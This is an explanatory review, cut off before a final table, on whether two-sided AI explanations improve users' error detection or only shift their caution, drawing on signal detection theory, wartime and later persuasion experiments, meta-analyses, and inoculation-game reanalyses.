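# Two-sided AI explanations: do they help users spot errors or only change how persuasive the AI is?

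## What is a two-sided AI explanation, and what would count as helping?

A two-sided AI explanation is a text, or a pair of texts, that gives reasons for and against an AI system's answer. A one-sided explanation gives only the reasons for it. Psychologists have studied two-sided messages since the 1940s, mostly to learn whether speakers persuade better when they admit that the other side has a case. With AI systems, the hope is instead that seeing the case against an answer will help readers notice when it is wrong. These readers usually have to decide whether to accept an answer they can't check.

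Suppose someone asks a chatbot which desert is the largest in the world, and it answers Antarctica. In a one-sided explanation, the chatbot might say that a desert is a region with very little rain or snow, commonly defined as less than 250 millimetres a year, and that much of the Antarctic interior gets less than 50. It might add that the continent covers about 14 million square kilometres, compared with about 9 million for the Sahara. A reader who expected the Sahara now has a reason to accept the chatbot's answer.

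The explanation could also raise objections without answering them. For example, it could say that most people use "desert" to mean hot, sandy land, that many lists put the Sahara first, and that Antarctica, which lies under kilometres of ice, hardly seems short of water. The reader then has to judge how strong these objections are.

A third version adds replies. Geographers don't define deserts by temperature. The Sahara is the largest *hot* desert. The ice built up from thin snowfall over a very long time because so little of it melts.

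Antarctica is the right answer, but the chatbot might have answered "the Sahara", and a fluent one-sided explanation of that answer is just as easy to write. A two-sided explanation would raise the objection that Antarctica is also dry enough to count and is one and a half times as large. The chatbot could then reply that nobody in ordinary speech calls an ice sheet a desert. That is a poor reply to a good objection, but a reader who knows no physical geography may not notice. Since rebuttals are as easy to write for wrong answers as for right ones, it is not obvious that the version with replies serves the reader better than the version without.

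### The formats and their names

Persuasion research calls a two-sided message refutational if it states opposing arguments and rebuts them, and nonrefutational if it leaves them unanswered. O'Keefe (2002), in *Persuasive Success And Normatively-Desirable Argumentative Conduct*, points out that simply comparing one-sided and two-sided messages misses this difference. O'Keefe is interested in what a responsible arguer owes an audience, and by that standard, mentioning an objection without answering it does not defend the arguer's position. But if an AI explanation is meant to help readers judge the answer, an unanswered objection may be what they need.

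In *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations*, Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati (2026) wrote prompts for a large language model (LLM), the type of program behind chatbots, to produce both kinds of explanation. Their one-sided prompt tells the model to explain in at most 250 words why a given answer is correct. The wording is the same when the answer is wrong. Their two-sided prompt asks for up to 250 words on why the answer might be correct and up to 250 on why it might be incorrect, and allows no other text. This leaves no room to rebut either side, so the format is nonrefutational.

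One of their examples is a calculus problem that the AI answers correctly, with π²/4 − 2. The case against this answer is that someone might misapply the symmetry rule that simplifies the integral, or get −1 instead of 1 for an intermediate step, which would lead to π²/4 + 2, another of the options. The AI's solution contains no such mistakes. The model produced these objections because it was prompted to give reasons against every answer, so their presence doesn't help a reader tell whether the answer is right. Their quality can help, but only if objections to wrong answers tend to look stronger than objections to right ones.

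Three neighbouring procedures come up often enough to need names.

- **Debate** is a procedure in which two AI systems argue for opposite answers and a judge decides. The two sides have separate authors, and where there is more than one round each side can answer the other.
- **Consultancy** is the usual comparison for debate. One AI system argues for one assigned answer, which may be the wrong one, and the judge hears nobody else.
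- **Inoculation** prepares people in advance. They meet a weakened form of a misleading argument, usually with a warning and a rebuttal, so that they resist it later.

### Three things the second side might change

If the chatbot answers the reader's desert question and then a hundred more, adding objections to every explanation could affect the reader in three quite different ways.

A two-sided explanation could improve discrimination, which is how well a person separates right answers from wrong ones, regardless of how readily they accept answers in general. The reader would then reject more wrong answers without rejecting more right ones, or accept more right answers without accepting more wrong ones.

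It could shift response bias, a person's general readiness to accept or reject answers, whether right or wrong. Many objections together make almost any answer look doubtful, so the reader might become warier of every answer and reject Antarctica along with the Sahara.

A two-sided explanation could also change the AI's credibility, meaning how honest and competent the reader thinks it is. *The impact of refutation on credibility*, a study of anti-drug and anti-drinking messages for teenagers, treats the credibility of the source and the credibility of the message as separate outcomes. The theory behind both is that people consider why a message was given. A seller has an obvious reason to praise a product, but one who admits a drawback appears to speak against their own interest, so buyers attribute the admission to honesty. They give less credit for a disclosure that looks forced, such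 as the health warning on a cigarette advertisement.

Users may credit a chatbot with honesty for listing objections, even when it does so because a prompt requires it. That credit goes to the system rather than to any one answer, so a two-sided explanation might make readers more likely to reject the answer at hand but also more likely to trust the chatbot in general. It is hard to predict which effect will be stronger, and neither depends much on whether the answer is right.

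Several writers on AI oversight make a similar distinction. In *Effective Human Oversight of AI-Based Systems*, Langer, Baum and Schlicker (2024) propose describing people who watch for AI errors by their sensitivity to errors and their tendency to report one. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (2026), a framework for human oversight, describes monitoring in the same terms. *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance* (2024) defines reliance statistically, as the probability that a person follows the AI's recommendation, and treats the difficulty of telling one situation from another as a separate source of loss.

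### Why fewer accepted errors is not enough

The worry behind most of this work is overreliance, which means accepting an AI answer that is wrong. *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making* (Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues, 2023) contrasts it with underreliance, which means failing to accept an answer that is right. A fall in overreliance is not enough to show that a format helps, because users may just be accepting fewer answers overall, including right ones. A user who rejects every answer never accepts a wrong one, but gets no benefit from the AI.

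Palod and colleagues define false trust as the share of accepted answers that are wrong. They note that a user who calls every answer wrong would do best on this measure while getting no use out of the system. (Strictly, that user's score is undefined, because they accept no answers.) The same problem is central to a dispute over inoculation games, whose critics say that players only become more suspicious of news in general.

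Signal detection theory can separate the two. Stafford, in *Helping people spot misinformation*, traces it to studies of radar operators in the Second World War, who had to decide whether a blip was an aircraft or static. An operator who reports every blip misses no aircraft but raises many false alarms, while one who reports only the clearest blips raises few false alarms but misses more aircraft. Either operator could be good or bad at telling aircraft from static.

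In this theory, an AI answer and its explanation give the user an impression of how likely the answer is to be right. Right answers tend to leave a stronger impression than wrong ones, but the two sets of impressions overlap, like a pair of bell curves. The user sets a threshold and accepts any answer whose impression is above it. Discrimination is the distance between the curves, and response bias is where the threshold sits.

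Two observed rates are enough to estimate both. Let H be the share of right answers that the user accepts, and F the share of wrong answers that the user accepts. Berger, Analytis and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond AI advice*, label advice-taking in this way: following right advice is a hit, following wrong advice a false alarm. The formulas, which Stanislaw and Todorov (1999), in *Calculation of signal detection theory measures*, set out for any task where someone must tell two classes of thing apart, are:

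d' = z(H) − z(F)

c = −½[z(H) + z(F)]

The function z turns a percentage into a position on a standard bell curve, counted in standard deviations from the middle. It gives the point that has that percentage of the curve below it. So z(50%) is 0, z(84%) is about 1 and z(16%) is about −1. The conversion stretches the ends of the scale: going from 50% to 60% is a step of only 0.25, while going from 89% to 99% is a step of 1.1. (At exactly 0% or 100% z is infinite, so researchers usually add half a response to each count before they calculate.)

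A d' of 0 means that the user accepts right and wrong answers at the same rate. A d' of 1 means that the centres of the two curves are one standard deviation apart. The user leans towards accepting answers if c is negative and towards rejecting them if c is positive. When c is 0, the user rejects right answers at the same rate as they accept wrong ones.

The sign of c is easy to misread when comparing papers. Many studies treat the *error* as the signal, so a hit means catching a wrong answer. Treating correct answers as the signal instead leaves d' unchanged but flips the sign of c, so the same cautious user has a positive c in one paper and a negative c in another.

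### An invented example

Suppose a user sees 100 right answers and 100 wrong ones with one-sided explanations, and accepts 80 of the right ones and 60 of the wrong ones. The difference between z(80%), which is 0.842, and z(60%), which is 0.253, gives a d' of about 0.59. The value of c is −0.55, which indicates a clear lean towards acceptance.

After the format changes, the user accepts 60 of the right answers and 37 of the wrong ones. Accepted errors have dropped by 23, more than a third, but the user also accepts 20 fewer right answers. z(60%) is 0.253 and z(37%) is −0.332, so the difference is again about 0.59, and only c has moved, to 0.04. The user has become harder to convince but no better at telling right answers from wrong ones. Anyone who looked only at overreliance would still call the new format a success.

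A real gain would look more like the last row of this table, where users accept fewer of the AI's wrong answers but still accept its right ones. The two columns on the right give the share of all judgements that are correct when 50% and 90% of the AI's answers are right.

| | H | F | d' | c | Accuracy, AI right 50% | Accuracy, AI right 90% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before the change | 80% | 60% | 0.59 | −0.55 | 60% | 76% |
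| After the change | 60% | 37% | 0.59 | 0.04 | 61.5% | 60.3% |
| A real gain | 80% | 37% | 1.17 | −0.25 | 71.5% | 78.3% |

A drop in false trust, the share of accepted answers that are wrong, doesn't show that the new format helps either. With half the answers right, 60 of the user's 140 acceptances were errors before the change (43%), compared with 37 of 97 afterwards (38%). False trust fell even though the user's judgement did not improve.

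A receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curve shows the same thing, with F on the horizontal axis and H on the vertical axis. A user who rejects every answer is at the bottom left corner, and one who accepts every answer is at the top right. If a user can't tell right answers from wrong ones, every threshold puts them on the straight diagonal between those corners. If they can partly tell them apart, their curve bows towards the top left, and it bows further the better they discriminate. In the invented example, the points before and after the change lie on the same curve, so the new format has only moved the user down it, whereas the real gain would put them on a higher curve.

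Researchers can trace the whole curve if they ask for ratings instead of a yes or no. *Mean rating difference scores are poor measures of discernment* (Higham, Modirrousta-Galian and Seabrooke, 2023) describes the procedure for a scale from 1 to 7. Researchers first count only the 7s as acceptances, which gives one pair of values for F and H. They then count 6s and 7s together for another pair, and so on down the scale. Finally, they join the points and measure the area underneath, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. A d' of 0.59 corresponds to an area of about 0.66, which means that a randomly chosen right answer would look more convincing to the user than a randomly chosen wrong one about two times in three. The area is also a safer measure than a d' from a single pair of rates, which assumes that the two bell curves are equally wide. Where they aren't, d' can change when only the threshold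 has moved.

A two-sided explanation helps users spot errors if it raises d', or the area under the curve, above what similar users achieve with a one-sided explanation. It should also beat the AI's answer alone, since it could easily improve on a harmful one-sided explanation and still be worse than no explanation. A shift in c doesn't mean that users' judgement has improved, though greater caution can be useful where the AI is often wrong or where errors have serious consequences.

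### Measures that can mislead

Overall accuracy, the share of all judgements that are correct, is a common measure. Of the 22 studies reviewed in *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (Raees and Papangelis, 2026), 16 reported it. When right and wrong answers are equally common, accuracy is an acceptable guide. University of Birmingham notes on detection theory give the formula for this case as 0.5 + (H − F)/2. In the table, moving the threshold raises accuracy by only 1.5 points.

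In the last column, where the AI is right 90% of the time, the same change of format, with the same d', cuts accuracy from 76% to 60%. A user who accepted every answer without reading it would score 90%, beating even the user with the real gain. Vasconcelos and colleagues raise this problem about earlier work in which explanations improved performance, since the improvement may come from blind trust if the AI is more accurate than the people using it. Berger and colleagues' model gives a matching result, in which a leaning towards acceptance raises accuracy if the AI is more accurate than the human but can lower it if the human is more accurate. A change in accuracy is therefore hard to interpret without the AI's error rate and both of the user's acceptance rates.

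People sometimes accept a right answer because they already knew it, and d' doesn't correct for this. Raees and Papangelis describe measures that try to do so by asking for the person's own answer first, then looking only at cases where the person and the AI differ. Palod and colleagues instead set out to choose questions that users can follow but can't solve. Without some such step, a high d' may come entirely from what users already knew about deserts.

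Trust ratings have a simpler problem, which is that they measure a person's attitude towards a system rather than whether they rely on it in each case. Raees and Papangelis note that someone may trust a system highly because it tends to agree with them, without ever assessing its advice, and that someone else may distrust a system but have to rely on it anyway. The gap between trust and reliance could be especially wide with two-sided explanations, since listing objections may make the AI seem candid whether or not anyone uses them. Higher trust after a change of format is evidence that the AI seems more credible. It would be an improvement only if the extra trust went mainly to correct answers, which a single rating of the whole system can't show.

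Differences between average ratings are the least obvious trap. Many studies ask people to rate true and false items, subtract the average for the false from the average for the true, and treat a bigger gap as better discernment. Higham and colleagues show that this subtraction doesn't cancel out general suspicion, even though suspicion might be expected to lower both averages alike. They begin with an anecdote about Higham's move from Canada, where the average undergraduate essay got about 70%, to Britain, where 70% is a first-class mark. He re-marked his first batch of essays, aiming for an average of about 62%, although his opinion of them had not changed.

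They then work through a model in which discrimination never varies: the curves for true and false news stay one standard deviation apart. When raters spread their answers across a seven-point scale, the gap between the average ratings for true and false news is about 1.0. If the raters become stricter, the gap grows to 1.18. If they instead return to an even-handed standard but give mostly 1s and 7s, it grows to 2.18. The area under the ROC curve hardly moves, varying by 0.019 across all three cases. With two-sided explanations, the error could well run the other way. Readers who have just seen objections to every answer may avoid the ends of the scale, giving a 3 or 5 where they would otherwise have given a 1 or 7. The averages would then move closer together, and the format would appear to have made readers worse at telling true from false when their discrimination had not changed.

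## When do two-sided messages persuade better than one-sided ones?

Persuasion researchers count a message as successful if the audience moves towards the speaker's conclusion, whether or not that conclusion is true. Their results still matter for AI explanations, because a format that makes every answer more persuasive also makes wrong answers more persuasive.

### The wartime radio experiment

In early 1945 the US Army had reports that soldiers were too optimistic about an early end to the war and that this was harming morale, so it issued a directive to convince them that much fighting remained. Producers of Army orientation programmes had often debated whether to mention the other side's arguments, and three psychologists, Carl Hovland, Arthur Lumsdaine and Fred Sheffield, used the length of the war as a topic to test this. They published the results in 1949 in *Experiments on Mass Communication*.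 Schramm (1960) reprints the chapter in *The Process and Effects of Mass Communication*.

The experiment used two radio programmes in which a commentator argued that beating Japan would take at least two years after V-E Day (victory in Europe). The one-sided programme ran for about 15 minutes and covered the distances in the Pacific, Japan's stockpiles, the main part of the Japanese army, which the Americans had not yet met in battle, and the determination of the Japanese people. The two-sided programme repeated this material exactly and added about four minutes on American advantages, such as naval superiority, Japan's shipping losses and its weaker industry. The commentator granted each advantage where it was relevant but denied that it changed the conclusion, which makes the programme hard to class as refutational or nonrefutational.

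In the first week of April 1945, men in eight training companies filled in what they took to be a general War Department survey, which included a question about how long the Pacific war would last after V-E Day. The following week, eight platoons heard the one-sided programme, eight heard the two-sided one and eight heard neither. All of them then answered the question again, in a questionnaire presented as a survey of their opinions of the programme or of their orientation meetings. The men gave no names, so the researchers matched each man's two questionnaires by date of birth, schooling and similar details. This left 625 men, 214 for each programme and 197 in the control group.

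Hovland and colleagues measured each programme's effect by taking the percentage of men who had lengthened their estimate by at least half a year and subtracting the percentage who had shortened it by at least as much. They then subtracted the same figure for the control group, whose estimates could also have shifted with the week's war news. By this measure, the two programmes were almost equally effective overall.

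The effects of the two programmes varied with the men's initial opinions. Among men who had expected a war of less than two years, and so disagreed with the commentator, the effect was 48% for the two-sided programme and 36% for the one-sided one. Among those who already expected two years or more, the effects were 23% and 52% respectively. Education seemed to matter too. The two-sided programme had more effect than the one-sided one on high-school graduates (49% against 35%) and less on non-graduates (31% against 46%).

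The simple rule of giving both sides to educated or hostile audiences, and one side to everybody else, is less well supported by the full breakdown than it first seems.

| Group | One-sided programme | Two-sided programme |
|---|---|---|
| Non-graduates who expected a short war | 44% | 51% |
| Non-graduates who expected a long war | 64% | −3% |
| Graduates who expected a short war | 30% | 44% |
| Graduates who expected a long war | 39% | 54% |

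The two-sided programme did better in three of the four groups, including the graduates who already agreed with the commentator. The one-sided programme did better only among non-graduates who already agreed, but the gap there is wide enough to account for both halves of the rule. Only about one man in four had expected a long war, and about half the sample had not finished high school, so each figure for that group probably comes from fewer than 30 men. Hovland and colleagues put the odds of such a gap arising by chance at less than 1 in 100, but warned that results for such small groups are very unstable. They suggested that the men in this group may never have considered the American advantages until the commentator listed them.

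An unplanned result of the experiment may be more useful to people who design AI explanations. Neither programme mentioned that the Soviet Union might join the war against Japan, because the Army could take no position on it. Less than a week before the men heard the programmes, Moscow announced that it would not renew its non-aggression pact with Japan. Asked on the questionnaire which important facts were missing, 23% of the men who had heard the two-sided programme listed Russian help, compared with 13% of those who had heard the one-sided one.

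The omission also made the two-sided programme seem less authoritative. Among men who expected a short war and were counting on a great deal of Russian help, 37% said the two-sided programme did a good job of giving the facts, compared with 53% for the one-sided programme. Among the other men who expected a short war, the figures were 61% for the two-sided programme and 56% for the one-sided. The two-sided programme's advantage in changing estimates was also smaller among those counting on Russia, at 7 points compared with 16 among the rest. In a pretest in March, when Russian help was less in the news, 347 infantrymen had judged the two-sided programme more complete.

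Hovland and colleagues concluded that audiences accept an openly one-sided case as one-sided, but expect a speaker who covers both sides to include every important point. A chatbot could likewise lose credibility if it lists several objections to its answer but misses the one the user has in mind. A user with no objection in mind would not notice the omission.

### What the meta-analyses found

One pair of radio programmes is weak evidence, since any difference may come from those particular scripts. Later researchers pooled many experiments in meta-analyses. Allen found in his 1991 *Meta-analysis comparing the persuasiveness of one-sided and two-sided messages* that experimenters had used "two-sided" for both refutational and nonrefutational messages. Refutational messages persuaded better than one-sided ones, and nonrefutational messages persuaded worse. Allen and colleagues had already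 found the same order across 17 messages when they compared the three types directly in *Testing a model of message sidedness* (1990).

O'Keefe published a further meta-analysis in *Communication Yearbook* (1999). He gives its main averages in *Persuasive Success And Normatively-Desirable Argumentative Conduct*. Refutational two-sided messages were on average more persuasive than one-sided ones across 42 studies (correlation of 0.08), while nonrefutational two-sided messages were on average less persuasive across 65 studies (correlation of −0.05).

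These correlations are small. Here, a correlation measures how closely people's final opinions go with the version they received, from 0 for no connection to 1 or −1 for a perfect one. Suppose equal numbers of people read a refutational and a one-sided message, and their opinions form two bell curves of the same width. With a correlation of 0.08, a randomly chosen reader of the refutational message would end up more persuaded than a randomly chosen reader of the one-sided message about 55 times in 100, compared with 50 if the two messages were equally persuasive. For a two-sided message that left objections unanswered, the figure would be about 47.

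O'Keefe also separated consumer advertising from other topics, and the results for credibility differed between the two. The table shows his results for each kind of two-sided message compared with a one-sided message.

| Topic | Kind of two-sided message | Credibility | Persuasion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Advertising | Refutational | No significant difference (few studies) | No significant difference (few studies) |
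| Advertising | Nonrefutational | Higher | No significant difference |
| Other topics | Refutational | Higher | Higher |
| Other topics | Nonrefutational | No significant difference | Lower |

The second row shows that people find an advertiser who admits a fault more believable but are, on average, no more persuaded by the advertisement. The last row may be a closer match for AI explanations, since someone who asks a chatbot about deserts is not reading an advertisement. If so, unanswered objections would make users less inclined to accept the answer and would not make the chatbot more credible. But users may well regard an AI company's product with some of the suspicion they have of advertisers, in which case the second row would be the better guide.

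Eisend's 2006 meta-analysis of advertising found more favorable results for two-sided messages, including better attitudes to the brand, stronger intentions to buy and higher credibility. Differences in method may explain some of the disagreement with O'Keefe. A later review by O'Keefe and Hoeken, *Message Design Choices Don't Make Much Difference to Persuasiveness* (2021), excluded Eisend's analysis because it treated several results from the same participants as if they were separate. Doing so can give extra weight to experiments with many measures and make an average look more certain than it is.

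O'Keefe's meta-analysis also examined whether the audience's education and initial position affected how well two-sided messages worked, and concluded that neither had a substantial influence. This is a serious problem for the rule from the wartime experiment, which depended heavily on one small group of soldiers. Whether a message answered the objections it raised made more difference than the audience's education or initial position.

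### The size and spread of the effects

O'Keefe and Hoeken collected meta-analyses of 30 choices that a writer of persuasive messages might face, such as whether to tell a story, use humour or state a conclusion outright. Together, the meta-analyses covered 1,149 studies and more than 280,000 participants. The median of the 30 average effects was a correlation of about 0.10. The choice between one-sided and two-sided messages had the smallest average effect of the 30, at −0.002.

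That figure looks worse than it is because it combines O'Keefe's 42 refutational comparisons with his 65 nonrefutational ones, and their opposite effects nearly cancel. The bigger problem is how much the results vary between studies. O'Keefe and Hoeken calculated a prediction interval for each choice, which is the range in which the effect should fall in 95% of similar future studies. For two-sided messages it ran from −0.277 to 0.273. This means that a randomly chosen reader of the two-sided version might be more persuaded than a randomly chosen reader of the one-sided version anywhere from 34 to 66 times in 100, depending on the study.

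Knowing the conditions, for instance that the message is refutational and not an advertisement, usually isn't enough to predict which format will persuade better. O'Keefe and Hoeken checked this for the message choices where they had enough studies. With one condition specified, 90 of 93 prediction intervals still included both positive and negative effects. With two conditions, 211 of 214 did. So even a writer who knows which format persuades better on average in similar circumstances can't count on it to do so for a particular message.

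Two versions of a message may both change many minds even if the difference between their effects is close to zero. But a company that adds rebuttals to its chatbot's explanations can't assume from this literature that the explanations will become more persuasive, let alone by how much, so it would have to test its own format.

### Why an admission might persuade

Researchers have offered several explanations of the average pattern, and each fits some of it.

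The best-known explanation is that an audience sees a speaker as more honest for admitting a drawback against their own interest. The message persuades better overall only if this also makes the speaker's other claims more believable, and by enough to outweigh the drawback itself.

If that is right, unanswered objections should raise credibility, especially where people expect the most bias. O'Keefe found this gain for advertising but not for other topics, which fits the account if people expect less bias on those topics. But the more credible advertisements were not more persuasive in O'Keefe's analysis, which casts doubt on the account's last step, from credibility to persuasion. It is also unclear why refutational messages on other topics should seem more credible, since a speaker who refutes every objection admits very little. Perhaps audiences see that speaker as knowledgeable rather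 than candid.

Allen thought his meta-analysis supported the discounting hypothesis, which predicted that two-sided messages would be more persuasive than one-sided ones. His results fit that prediction only for refutational two-sided messages, since nonrefutational ones were less persuasive than one-sided messages.

Crowley and Hoyer (1994) tried to explain why studies of two-sided persuasion had produced inconsistent results. In their framework, the outcome depends on how much negative information a message contains, where in the message it appears, how important the drawback is and whether the drawback is connected with some other quality of the product. For example, a car maker might safely admit that a car is cramped if buyers take that to mean it is easy to park. They also draw on the theory of optimal arousal, according to which people enjoy moderately surprising things. An advertisement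 that admits a fault is moderately surprising, so people might like it without drawing any conclusion about the advertiser's honesty.

When Hovland and colleagues planned their experiment, they expected listeners who disagreed with the commentator to spend the programme silently rehearsing their own arguments, and to resent hearing none of them. Raising those arguments early should give such listeners less reason to be distracted or annoyed, and answering them should weaken the objections. But the programme's producers worried that listeners who had never thought of an objection would now have a reason to doubt.

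This account explains why rebutting objections matters so much. Rebuttals remove doubts people already have, while unanswered objections can create new ones, so refutational messages should persuade better than one-sided ones and nonrefutational messages should persuade worse. Allen and O'Keefe both found this pattern. There is also some evidence for the part about resentment. *Study suggests persuasive messaging can help counter vaccine misinformation by mitigating anger* (Ellwood, 2021) describes research in which refutational messages improved attitudes to vaccines by making people less angry.

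The account also predicts that two-sided messages will work best on people who already have objections, which should mean opponents and the well informed. Here O'Keefe's findings on initial position and education count against it. A defender could say that most people can think of some objection to most claims, even claims they agree with, so the groups differ less than Hovland and colleagues supposed. (Whether a rebuttal also helps people resist the same objection later is a separate question, which research on inoculation addresses.)

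Objections may also make people think harder. In Richard Petty and John Cacioppo's 1986 elaboration likelihood model, how much people think about a message is an important influence on how it persuades them. O'Keefe describes many experiments in this tradition in *Persuasive Success And Normatively-Desirable Argumentative Conduct*. Typically, the experimenters gave people either strong or weak arguments and told some of them that the issue would affect them personally. Strong arguments were generally more persuasive, and the gap was wider among people who were told the issue would affect them.

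If objections make readers pay attention in the same way, a two-sided format should make sound messages more persuasive and unsound ones less so. This is the only one of these explanations under which two-sided messages would clearly help readers tell the two apart. Readers who think the speaker is honest will more readily believe both sound and unsound claims, and a clever rebuttal can lead readers to dismiss a good objection as well as a bad one.

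There is little evidence for it, though. Allen used the elaboration likelihood model to predict that the effect of a two-sided message would depend on whether the audience was already favourable, and reported that his results were inconsistent with the model. But that is only one prediction, and it doesn't concern the quality of the arguments. A better test would give people strong and weak arguments in both formats, and see whether the two-sided format widened the gap in persuasiveness between them. An average across many messages can't show this, because if the two-sided format made strong arguments more persuasive and weak ones less persuasive, the two effects could cancel out.

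### Two-sided messages about contested science

Recent work looks at people who reject a scientific consensus. *Using two-sided messages to combat misinformation* (2025), an overview in *Behavioral Science & Policy*, presents two-sided messages as a potential way to correct false beliefs and make people more open to corrections.

Some evidence suggests that two-sided messages can make people more open to opposing views. In two experiments by Xu and Petty, described by the British Psychological Society, 375 Americans read messages that opposed their views on gun control or on letting Nazis speak in high schools. People whose views had a strong moral basis were more open to messages that gave both sides. *Two-Sided Messages Promote Openness for a Variety of Deeply Entrenched Attitudes* (Xu and Petty, 2024) extended the finding to less moral topics in three further studies with 963 participants.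 The studies measured how open people said they were to the opposing position, which is easier to change than the position they hold.

*Combining Order and Consistency Effects in Two-Sided Messages* (2026), by Liekefett and Becker, measured the beliefs themselves. Its three experiments involved 1,124 people in Germany who believed in homeopathy. Most read two texts, one about individual studies that seem to show that homeopathy works, and one explaining that the evidence as a whole shows it is no better than a placebo. Some read about the favourable studies first, and others read about the overall evidence first. The participants then said whether they still believed homeopathy works.

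In the first two experiments, participants also rated how trustworthy they found research on homeopathy after reading each text. People who read the favourable studies first were 15 or 16 percentage points more likely to say at the end that homeopathy doesn't work. Liekefett and Becker think this is because these people had just called the research trustworthy and would have felt awkward dismissing it a moment later, when the findings were unfavourable.

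The third experiment, with 516 participants, tested this by leaving out the rating between the texts for some groups. In the groups with the rating, reading the favourable studies first raised the share of people who rejected homeopathy by 18 percentage points. In the groups without it, the order made no significant difference.

It also included a one-sided message, which gave only the consensus and changed more minds than any of the four two-sided versions. The difference was significant for three of the four. It was not significant for the version that gave the favourable studies first and then asked for a rating, but the researchers point out that this doesn't prove the two messages were equally good.

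The result looks like O'Keefe's pattern for nonrefutational messages on topics other than advertising. The text about the consensus outweighed the favourable studies but did not explain what was wrong with them, and Liekefett and Becker suggest that a more explicit rebuttal might have helped. The favourable studies did some damage because they gave believers a scientific reason to go on believing.

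### Agreement and accuracy

The homeopathy experiments come closer than most persuasion research to measuring better judgement, because participants who changed their minds moved towards the truth. But everyone started with the same false belief, so a message that made people suspicious of all medicine would have scored just as well. To measure whether people could tell true claims from false ones, the experiments would also have had to include claims about treatments that work and check that people still accepted them.

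The large meta-analyses also don't test whether a two-sided format helps an audience tell a sound message from an unsound one. Their outcomes are beliefs, attitudes, intentions, behaviour and credibility. O'Keefe and Hoeken compare strong and weak arguments, but don't also vary whether the message gives both sides. Across 13 studies, strong arguments were more persuasive, with an average correlation of 0.19. This means a randomly chosen reader of a strong argument would be more persuaded than a randomly chosen reader of a weak one about 61 times in 100. The prediction interval included zero, so a new study might find no advantage. Audiences do respond to the quality of arguments, but not strongly or dependably enough for a designer to rely on them to recognise a bad rebuttal.

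The wartime experiment is the clearest case of a message persuading people of something that turned out to be wrong. Most military experts in early 1945 agreed with the commentator that the war against Japan would be long, but Japan announced its surrender little more than three months after V-E Day. The soldiers who had expected a short war were right, and the two-sided programme was more effective than the one-sided one at changing their minds.

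## Does inoculation sharpen judgement or only make people more suspicious?

A two-sided message can also prepare people for arguments they will hear later, an effect that an opinion survey straight after the message won't detect. Arthur Lumsdaine, one of the psychologists behind the wartime radio experiment, and his colleague Irving Janis tested for this effect in a study published in 1953. They played high-school students a recorded talk arguing that the Soviet Union would be unable to make large numbers of atomic bombs for at least five years. One version included only arguments for this forecast, while the other also mentioned arguments against it. A week later, half of the students in each group heard a second speaker argue the opposite.

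Among students who did not hear the second speaker, the two versions were about equally persuasive, much like the two Army programmes. The second speaker undid almost all of the one-sided version's effect but very little of the two-sided version's. Lumsdaine and Janis suggested that students who had reached the conclusion with the opposing arguments in mind had a basis for discounting those arguments when they heard them again. They called such listeners "inoculated".

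The Soviet Union tested its first atomic bomb in August 1949, a few months after the experiment. The two-sided version had helped students keep believing a forecast that soon looked doubtful, even though the speaker who argued against it was closer to the truth.

### McGuire's vaccine

In the early 1960s the psychologist William McGuire developed the medical comparison into a theory. A vaccine contains a virus too weak to cause illness but strong enough to make the body produce antibodies, and McGuire thought a weak attack on a belief could likewise prompt people to build defences. He and Demetrios Papageorgis tested this on truisms, beliefs that hardly anyone in the United States disputed, such as that people should brush their teeth after every meal. McGuire reasoned that people who had never heard these beliefs attacked would have had no motive to defend them and no practice at doing so.

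Some students read arguments for a truism, and others read objections to it followed by rebuttals. When the students later read a stronger attack on the truism, those who had seen the objections rebutted held on to it better than those who had read only supporting arguments.

Researchers still divide an inoculation into the same two elements, which *Inoculating Against Fake News About COVID-19* describes. Threat is a warning that someone is going to attack or mislead you, meant to motivate you to defend your view. Refutational preemption, or prebunking, gives you the opposing argument in advance, along with reasons to reject it. In one experiment, researchers partly protected participants from misinformation about climate change by warning them that some political actors try to mislead people on the subject, then giving them facts and arguments against the misinformation before they saw it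 in full.

McGuire and Papageorgis also varied the later attack. Some students faced objections they had already seen rebutted, while others faced new ones. Students could resist the familiar objections by remembering the rebuttals, but they resisted the new ones nearly as well, although nothing they had read answered them. McGuire's explanation was that the threat had motivated them to think of their own defences.

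Resistance to attack is encouraging if the belief is true and the attack is misleading. However, one of McGuire's truisms was that everyone should have a yearly chest X-ray to check for tuberculosis, which doctors no longer recommend. He measured only whether students kept their belief, so he could not tell whether they had seen through a bad argument or become suspicious of all objections, including good ones.

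### Teaching the techniques

A rebuttal written in advance protects people against only one false story, and false stories appear faster than anyone can write rebuttals. Jon Roozenbeek and Sander van der Linden therefore proposed a "broad-spectrum vaccine" that teaches the techniques many false stories share.

Their best-known version is *Bad News*, a free browser game in which the player spreads misinformation on an imitation of Twitter to gain followers and credibility. The game rewards six techniques: discrediting opponents, using emotional language, polarising groups, impersonating people through fake accounts, spreading conspiracy theories, and trolling to provoke outrage. More than a million people have played it, and it is available in over 20 languages.

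In the first evaluation, published in 2019, about 14,000 people rated the reliability of the same headlines before and after playing the game. They rated the fake headlines as less reliable afterwards, which Roozenbeek and van der Linden took as preliminary evidence that the game works. Several later studies found similar results. But the ratings for fake headlines could fall because people got better at telling them from real ones, or because people became more inclined to rate any headline as unreliable.

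### The reanalysis

In *Gamified Inoculation Interventions Do Not Improve Discrimination Between True and Fake News*, Modirrousta-Galian and Higham (2023) reanalysed data from five studies of *Bad News* and a similar game, *Go Viral!*. They drew ROC curves from the participants' ratings instead of comparing the averages. Where the true and fake headlines were comparable, neither game improved players' ability to tell them apart, but players became more likely to call any headline false.

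A shift of this kind could do more harm than good. Modirrousta-Galian and Higham point out that people who wrongly reject the evidence for COVID-19 vaccines may do more damage than people who wrongly believe that 5G masts cause the disease. Most people also see far more true news than false, and they already lean towards doubt. In *Belief in & interventions against misinformation*, Pfänder and Altay (2025) summarise 303 results from 67 papers. People rated true news as more accurate than false news in 298 of these results, but in 203 they made more errors on true news than on false.

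Modirrousta-Galian and Higham caution that the shift can't be explained from the ratings alone. Players may have set themselves a stricter standard for believing a headline, or the game may have made every headline look less credible while their standard stayed the same. Response bias changes in the same way in both cases.

*Re-Examining the Bad News Game*, by Seabrooke, Modirrousta-Galian and Higham, later collected the results of experiments on the game, including ones led by Roozenbeek, Basol, Maertens, Iyengar and Leder. The table below gives a selection. Each figure is a Cohen's d (which is different from d'), the change in standard deviations from the test before the game to the test after it. Positive figures mean better discrimination or more suspicion, and asterisks mark statistically significant changes.

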